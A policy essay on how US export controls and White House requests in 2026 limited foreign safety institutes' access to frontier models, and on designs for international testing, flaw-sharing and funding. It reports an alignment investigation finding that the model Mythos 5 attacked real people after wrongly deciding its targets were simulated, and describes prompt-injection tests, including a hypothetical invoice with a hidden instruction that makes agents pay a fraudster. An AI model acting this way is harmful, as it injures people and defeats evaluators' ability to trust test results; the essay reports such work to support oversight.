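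The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such a letter can take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners worldwide.

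Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its legal reasoning seems to be as follows:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and these two models qualify.
2. The department can also require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
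3. Letting people use a model over the internet releases the technology to them.
4. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

The weakest part is the claim that using a model releases it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the department, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would extend controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters didn't think existing law covered it.

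Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version programmers write and read, can count as a deemed export. Giving them the version a computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct something like the source from it. A Fable 5 user gets even less, since the model never leaves the server.

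The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of this. The concern has some merit, but it supports limits on suspicious mass use better than a ban on a British government tester. The part of the letter about the military-intelligence rule also does little to justify excluding AISI, because the rule concerns particular countries and Britain isn't one of them.

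Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority at least plausible. In his analysis, much depends on what the government intends to control. The narrower options would affect evaluators too.

| What the government controls | Which evaluators it would affect |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work directly with the weights, and any foreign institute that wants its own copy |
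| Dangerous answers | Foreign testers who try to make the model write attack code or give similar help |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign tester, including those who only want to measure bias |

Most foreign evaluators could still work under a control on model weights, because they usually test models on the developer's servers. A control on dangerous answers would hinder them much more, because safeguard tests try to get a model to produce those answers.

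Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that argument.

Washington may not need that question settled to get its way. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI began with such a group without needing an order, and called the step short-term. The request also shows that the restrictions weren't only about Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models and had reason to suspect a grudge.

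Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the June order before a House committee in July. He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and had not simply reacted to a phone call. He confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order and said such letters didn't require it. When asked what would happen if the next company declined to cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). After that answer, companies may treat a request for voluntary cooperation much like an order.

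In July a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their cyber models. A foreign evaluator would care more about who can keep it off those lists than about whether companies take part voluntarily.

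### The request to keep new models from AISI

AISI was also left out on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners.

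Yet AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. For a few weeks, observers could see the handling of Mythos 5.1 as one company's decision about one model.

That became harder on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

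A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

This is a serious reason. Suppose a new model can find an unknown flaw in the software that controls American power stations. Until the operators repair it, anyone with access to the model could cause harm, whether through bad intentions, a stolen password or a careless test. Letting American agencies look first would give the operators a head start, as coordinated disclosure does for developers. The US government, unlike AISI, is responsible for those power stations. The official was also describing a delay, not a permanent refusal. If British companies led the field, the British government might well ask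 for the same.

The claim about "every new frontier model" could be true even though AISI saw GPT-6 Astra before its release, because American agencies may have finished with the model before AISI saw it.

But the argument doesn't justify every such delay. British power stations run much of the same software, so if AISI finds a flaw in it, the repair protects Americans too. AISI is also one of the safer places to send a dangerous model, because it belongs to an allied government with its own cybersecurity agency, although the July incident weakened that claim. The argument is weakest for models the public can already use. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, keeping it from AISI couldn't give anyone a head start, and AISI could open an account like any other customer. But it would lack the version without safeguards and the chance to report problems before the launch.

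How much damage the policy does depends mostly on timing. If American agencies used all 30 days of early access that the June framework allows before AISI started, AISI would have no time left. If they finished in 20, AISI would have ten days. That can be enough for some work, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, but testing safeguards tends to take longer. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, the American government, AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. Letting both countries test at the same time would avoid the problem, but it would remove the head start that the American official wanted.

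The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times. The 17 days between Politico's report and the Telegraph's are only a rough measure of how long the restriction lasted, because officials may have made the request well before Politico heard of it, and AISI had already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since the start of September.

The British government saw the reversal as an opportunity. It was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November show that access did resume, at least at OpenAI.

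The dates for four models show how uneven access was.

| Model | First release | AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Tested it in April | No access by mid-May |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Was using it in July | ENISA was testing it by about 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access before release | ENISA had no access in mid-September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | ENISA had access within about a week |

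AISI got better access than the EU to most of these models, even without the EU's legal powers. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 came out two days apart under the same American government, yet OpenAI's model reached both foreign evaluators quickly and Anthropic's reached neither. Mythos 5.1 was a restricted model with relaxed safeguards, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's recent experience of an export order may explain more. Foreign access to the most sensitive models seems to require Washington's consent, but the developer also has to agree.

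Observers drew different lessons from September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a worrying precedent. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. That would help with a reluctant company, but a British law couldn't compel a company to send Britain something that American law forbade it to send.

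McBride's prediction may still come true, but the reversal is slight evidence against it, because an administration that wanted AISI gone could have kept the request in place.

### How these delays compare with earlier ones

European users sometimes had to wait for American models before 2026, usually for a different reason. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain, and used public sources to infer the most likely reason for any delay.

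Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, 68 cases in all. The study tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any, but most of the period studied came before the relevant parts of the act applied. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

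Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. But more models went only to selected organisations, and the June order followed. The study concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access to frontier AI than European regulation.

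That conclusion is plausible, but the 375 releases offer little support for it. The June order came after the dataset ended, so the study couldn't have counted how often such events happen. Its method could also exaggerate the role of regulation before 2026, because public explanations for a delay often come from the company, which would rather blame a regulator than admit that its product wasn't ready.

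Another limitation is that the study measures when customers could use a model, while evaluators want access before release. A model that went on sale in London and San Francisco on the same morning would count as having no delay, even if AISI had been excluded from testing it beforehand. If Washington mainly restricts pre-release testing, future studies of this kind could find that Europe has excellent access even though its evaluators get models too late.

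### Whether anyone missed a flaw or prevented an attack

Critics argue that the restrictions made everyone less safe. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. More than 80 security leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter saying the June order made it harder to find and fix software flaws. The government's defenders argue that it kept a dangerous tool from America's adversaries.

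Nobody has identified a flaw that AISI or ENISA would have found in time with earlier access, or an attack that the restrictions stopped. Either would be hard to prove. Critics of the restrictions would need to find a flaw after the release and show that the excluded testers would probably have caught it. The US government would need to show that an attacker had wanted one of these models and couldn't do the same damage with another, and it might have to keep its best evidence secret.

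The best indirect evidence comes from AISI's work with Mythos 5 after the controls ended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations to find out why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

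This finding is valuable because a developer might otherwise dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model knew it was being tested. A foreign institute, AISI, found it in Mythos 5, which the American government had barred to foreigners a few weeks earlier. AISI could not have done this work if the controls had lasted through the summer. American testers might have made the same discovery, but there is no sign that they had.

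The same case also supports the other side, because if the controls had lasted through the summer, Mythos 5 could not have attacked anyone from AISI's computers in July.

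## Ways to share the work between countries

By October 2026, foreign evaluators knew that the US government could delay their access to American models. Governments can depend less on a single host country by sharing the work, and a network of government AI institutes has been trying one way of doing this since November 2024.

### The network and its joint tests

The network first met in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, India and Brazil are not members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" and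 describes the work better, because members mostly study how to test AI systems and don't rule on whether a particular model is safe.

The United States has been an influential but irregular member. It helped lead the first joint test and hosted the San Diego meeting, but did not take part in the third test. NIST (2026) reported that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of the US centre's efforts, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026, having just completed their first guide to good practice, which builds on NIST's guidance. American methods therefore reach the other institutes even when the United States does not take part in a test.

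The joint tests are the best evidence of how well the institutes can work together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, which took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on the same public sets of questions. One set contained school maths problems, and another contained reading passages with some questions that the passages didn't answer.

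| Score out of 100 | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths, after comparing code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths came mostly from the institutes' software, which differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's reply and in the length of reply it allowed. The gap in reading arose because the Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. If a regulator had required a score of 80 in reading, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore.

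Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, published in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Singapore ran the multilingual tests on its own platform, and each institute had people check the answers in the languages it covered (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). In Swahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

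The third exercise, in July 2025, involved every member except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools so that they couldn't hurt anyone. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

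Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked their verdicts. The models' verdicts differed from the annotators' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some annotators also saw harm where others saw none, and the institutes had to discuss questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

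The Canadian team, which tested the agents in Farsi, made the most useful observation. When the user's request was innocent, the agents scored better in Farsi than in English, including when someone had planted a malicious instruction. The team concluded that this was only because the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Someone who saw only the scores would probably have thought the agents were safer in Farsi.

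Britain led the other part, which tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two downloadable models on 119 exercises, usually ten times each. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely changed the results. Mistakes in the tests mattered more. One exercise gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

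These exercises were small, and most of the results on fraud and leaks come from a single run per language. Still, they suggest that two competent governments can test the same model in good faith and get noticeably different results.

### Dividing the tests and accepting the results

Countries could divide the tests so that each does what it is good at. To some extent the network already does this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists each institute's role in all three exercises, based on the published reports. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, on topics such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring tools. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

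The smaller participants may have chosen this, and the reports may not mention everything they did. But Adan and colleagues are right that contributing tasks is different from being able to run the test. If Singapore left the network, Kenya would still have its ten tasks but might have no way to run them. Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead at least one type of test, including the scoring, and to have its own access to the models and computing power, as well as the right to publish separately.

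This would cost more, since ten institutes would each need equipment that one could provide for all of them. Starting with pairs of institutes might cost less. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise with their own test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The two institutes learned from each other, and either could probably repeat the test alone.

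The third exercise was the network's largest so far, and it went ahead without testers from the United States, the most powerful member, although the British part used software that the US centre had written. Losing the United States would therefore do limited damage to work on released models. Work on unreleased models depends on access, and nine institutes without access could do little more than one.

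Mutual recognition of results would go further than dividing the tests. The United States and the EU have committed to pursuing such an agreement for cybersecurity. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* suggests using it as the basis for a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, which could settle disputes over export controls before they escalated. Such a forum would have been useful in June 2026, though it is very unlikely that it would have stopped an order that Washington issued on a Friday afternoon.

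For recognition to work, governments would need to agree on how to run and report tests as well as which questions to ask. The network's guide covers many of the details that caused trouble in 2024, such as settings, scoring and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full abilities. But in February 2026 the members still hadn't agreed on how much information about a test to share or how closely reports should follow a standard template, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as biological test questions. That is sensible, but the exception covers the tests that matter most to other governments, so they would have to take those results on trust.

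Recognition could start with released models, where a doubtful government can rerun some of the tests itself.

### One flaw and three developers

Reports of flaws are harder to share than tests. Suppose a researcher in Nairobi finds that a hidden instruction in a Kiswahili invoice can make AI agents pay a fraudster. The attack works on agents from two American companies, which run their models on their own servers, and on one from a Chinese company, which offers its model both as a service and as a download.

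Ideally, all three companies would hear about the flaw on the same day. Governments, and businesses that run their own copies of the Chinese model, would learn only that a serious flaw exists. After a fixed delay, the public would get an explanation that leaves out the working invoice, because the invoice would still work on the downloaded copies.

The first step is the hardest. If China's rules on software vulnerabilities cover AI models, the Chinese company would have to tell a ministry within 48 hours about an attack that also works on two American models. Telling the American companies a week earlier would reduce that danger, but it would leave the Chinese company's users exposed for longer and give the company little reason to cooperate next time. The US government might also keep quiet about a flaw it found useful. Telling everybody at once seems better, at least for flaws that enable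 fraud. The case for a head start would be stronger for a flaw that let an attacker shut down power stations.

In the present network, the researcher could go to Kenya's institute, whose staff can read the invoice and could ask colleagues in London to confirm the attack. This would be an advantage because the AI judges did so badly in Kiswahili. But the network doesn't seem to have a procedure for flaw reports, and it has no Chinese member, so someone would have to contact the Chinese company separately. Mutual recognition would help only later, when one country could check the repairs on behalf of the others.

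A trusted third country could write to all three companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to use its position outside both AI superpowers to lead research on difficult subjects, such as how to verify what an AI agent has done. Receiving flaw reports would be a natural extension of that role. But Britain is an American ally, and a Chinese company might suspect that anything it told AISI would reach the American government. Singapore could be a better choice because it has good relations with both powers and helped lead all three joint tests, although it would be under more pressure than Britain if either power objected.

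Neither Britain nor Singapore could order a repair. A country with a large market might be able to require one by making repairs a condition of sale. This would work fairly well on the two American services and on the Chinese company's own service, but not on copies of its model. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours and 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, but anyone could still download the model.

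CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, would therefore put legal duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The platforms could remove a flawed version or attach a warning, which would help people who hadn't downloaded it yet. Kenyans would benefit too if the companies repaired their services worldwide, but European officials would decide whether a scam in Kiswahili was serious enough to press the companies to act.

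The most ambitious design is a treaty body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman's forum would be one version, under American leadership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out another, which would grow out of the network in stages:

1. The national institutes test frontier models and develop their network.
2. Governments agree on safeguards at international summits.
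3. The agency monitors whether countries comply, and eventually tries out inspections of data centres.
4. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency has certified may import the most advanced chips.

The agency's power comes from the last stage. Belfield points out that some steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies in the world, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers. A country that wanted chips would have to let the inspectors in, unless it could make good enough chips itself. Belfield accepts that the designs would make much less sense if leading models stopped needing enormous amounts of computing power.

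The agency could notify all its members at once and would be hard for one government to close, but it would be poorly suited to the Kiswahili invoice case. It is meant to prevent unsafe or secret training of the largest models, and cutting off a country's chips because one company was slow to fix an invoice scam would be far out of proportion. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

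| Design | Who hears first | Who can compel a repair | Who pays | What remains if the host or lead country withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Kenya's institute, then members it asks for help | Only national governments | Each member, for its own institute | The other members and their published methods |
| Divided testing | The member responsible for fraud or Kiswahili | Only national governments | Each member, for its own speciality | Everything except that speciality |
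| Mutual recognition | Whoever already receives reports | Each regulator, in its own market | The country that does the test | Other regulators, who must start testing for themselves |
| Trusted third country | All three companies | Nobody | The host's taxpayers | Published work, and unfixed reports if another country has copies |
| Market access | The market's regulator and the companies | The regulator, for services sold there | Taxpayers, or fees on companies | Regulators in other markets |
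| Treaty body | The companies and member governments | Members, perhaps by withholding chips | Members, by an agreed formula | The treaty, and staff who could move elsewhere |

No arrangement can compel all three companies to repair every copy. The US government has the most power over two of them, and the Chinese government has the most over the third. A publication deadline may be the only pressure that works on all three, and any host country can set one.

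The case also shows the drawback of leaving China out. At a G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding rules, according to the German Marshall Fund. The coalition would also restrict the chip trade to keep out adversaries, but it would do little about the third company's model.

Including more countries also has a drawback. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three possible groups for writing safety standards.

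| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded countries | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High |
| Countries worldwide | Low | High | Low |

The ratings are Fort's own judgement, and they concern standards, not flaw reports. But Fort usefully points out that different groups can handle different tasks. Like-minded countries could agree on how dangerous a model is allowed to be, which depends on their values. The United States and China might agree on a joint plan for responding to incidents, since each can want a reliable way to contact the other without accepting the other's values.

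### Who should pay

A shared institution needs a rule for dividing its costs. The three obvious options are to charge each country according to its national income, charge it according to how much it uses the models, or put a levy on developers. An illustrative figure for the total cost is $100 million a year, the sum that Sexton thinks the US centre needs.

If countries paid in proportion to national income, the United States would owe about $26 million, China about $17 million and Kenya about $100,000. These shares are easy to calculate, and poor countries could afford them. But one or two governments would provide much of the budget and could threaten to stop paying. The World Health Organization lost its largest government funder when the United States left in January 2026. Capping any one country's share at, say, 15% would reduce this risk, but the other countries would have to make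 up the difference.

Contributions based on use would more closely match the benefit each country gets, since a country with many users has more to lose from a flaw, and would spread the cost more widely. But the institution would have to rely on developers for most of the usage figures needed to calculate its own income. Nobody can count the people who run downloaded models, so a country that relied mainly on Chinese open-weight models might pay almost nothing. India, which has many users but modest incomes, could reasonably call the rule unfair.

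The advantage of a levy is that the companies creating the risk would pay for the testing. If developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would be enough. The danger is that the institution starts to treat developers as customers, as credit-rating agencies did with the issuers they rated. A compulsory levy avoids much of this if a public body collects the money and developers can't choose their tester or reduce their payment after a bad result.

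A levy on AI sales would make the institution's income rise with those sales, so advising against a release could slightly reduce its budget. Fixing the budget for several years would help. The levy would also raise little from companies that give their models away, and a Chinese company with no American or European sales could refuse to pay.

Adan and colleagues offer some evidence on how funding affects evaluators' independence, from 12 African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. They asked whether a supplier could withdraw the money, computing power or access to models during the project. The two teams they rated highly independent controlled these resources themselves. One, Uganda's Sunbird AI, had a foundation grant, and the other used its university's computers and paid for some extra capacity. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on suppliers' free credits were rated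 "partial" at best. One of these teams used free credits from OpenAI to benchmark models that included OpenAI's.

Twelve projects is a small sample, and the result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, it suggests that who pays probably matters less than whether the payer can stop paying in the middle of the work. A compulsory levy on developers or a government grant guaranteed for five years would be better than a levy that developers could withhold or a grant that a minister could cancel by letter.

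None of the 12 projects had permanent computing power, staff and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the staff and the mandate but, as far as the public record shows, not the computing power. Rich members of a shared institution could therefore do a lot for its independence by paying for its computing power directly, with no right to take it back.

### Mixed designs

Most realistic arrangements would combine parts of these designs. The evaluator could, for example, stay in the United States but guarantee seats for foreign staff. Each seat should at least let its holder read the results, but it would be worth much more if each country could also lead a type of test and publish separately, as Adan and colleagues recommend for joint tests. Unlike an observer who only read the final report, a Kenyan staff member might test the model on a Kiswahili invoice before release, when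 problems would be easy to fix.

The weak point is American export law. A guaranteed seat would be worthless without an exemption agreed in advance, because the order of June 2026 cut off even foreigners inside the United States. The exemption would have to be in a law or treaty, since a department that granted it by letter could withdraw it the same way. In return, allies could offer to cooperate on export controls. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, so American controls work much better with their help.

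Another option is a single clearinghouse that keeps copies of its records in several countries. Extra copies would make it easier to steal details of unfixed flaws. To reduce that risk, the clearinghouse would encrypt the records and split the key into five shares, so that any three shares could open them but two would reveal nothing. Five countries would each keep one share and a copy of the encrypted records.

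Suppose each country had a 2% chance of leaking what it held in a given year. If five countries each held an ordinary copy, the records would leak in nearly 10% of years. With a split key, a thief would need three shares, and three would leak in the same year about 0.008% of the time. If each country also had a 5% chance of withdrawing, the records would become unreadable in about 0.1% of years, compared with 5% if one country held the only copy.

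These figures are too optimistic because they are based on treating the five countries as independent. A spy agency that can break into one government may well break into three, and allies might withdraw together. The clearinghouse also needs a readable copy for its daily work, and that copy is as exposed as before. But the split key would protect against the host's withdrawal, its main purpose, at very little extra risk. Choosing five countries that don't all take the same side would reduce the risk further.

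The records wouldn't be much use without people who know how to handle them. The members should agree beforehand which institution would take over, and let it handle some cases every year, much as ENISA already does part of CVE's work.

A third option would combine the EU's legal powers with outside expertise. For models on the European market, the Commission could appoint METR or people who have worked at AISI as its independent experts. This needs no treaty and would work for the invoice flaw in all three companies' services if those services were sold in Europe. It wouldn't help much with unreleased models.

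### What governments want

Britain has the most ambitious public position. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, and its leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026).

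In *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, Carter (2026) describes Burnham presenting Britain as a possible bridge between countries. But in the same speech, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. The partnership links the two defence ministries and does not cover AISI's access to models. An alliance with one superpower also makes Britain a less convincing bridge to the other.

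The British government has moved towards firmer domestic rules. Butcher reported in October that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was about to argue that frontier developers can't be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to tighten the rules for critical infrastructure operators on reporting AI-related security breaches. This would give Britain better information about harm at home, but no new power to test American models.

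The EU seems more interested in securing its own access and expertise. According to the German Marshall Fund, the European Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI aims to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to set up structured ways of getting secure access to the most advanced ones. That would improve on ENISA's experience with Mythos, when the agency had to petition a private company for access. CEPS had argued in June that the AI Office should test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report. Even if the plan gives Europe better testers, it can't oblige the US government to let them see a model early.

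A few hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. He has also argued that American developers should largely police themselves. His position makes a treaty body with power over American companies very unlikely under his administration. But the United States is still a member of the network, and it restored AISI's access in October. The administration appears willing to cooperate on how to measure models and to make deals with particular allies, as long as it can later withdraw.

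China's position is harder to judge. Belfield noted in 2024 that China had committed to setting up an AI safety institute, but China has not joined the network. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits of AI. Kenya might find that more attractive than a coalition of rich countries. But a clearinghouse in Shanghai would raise the same doubts as one in Washington, and American developers would be reluctant to report unfixed flaws to it while China's 48-hour rule was in force.
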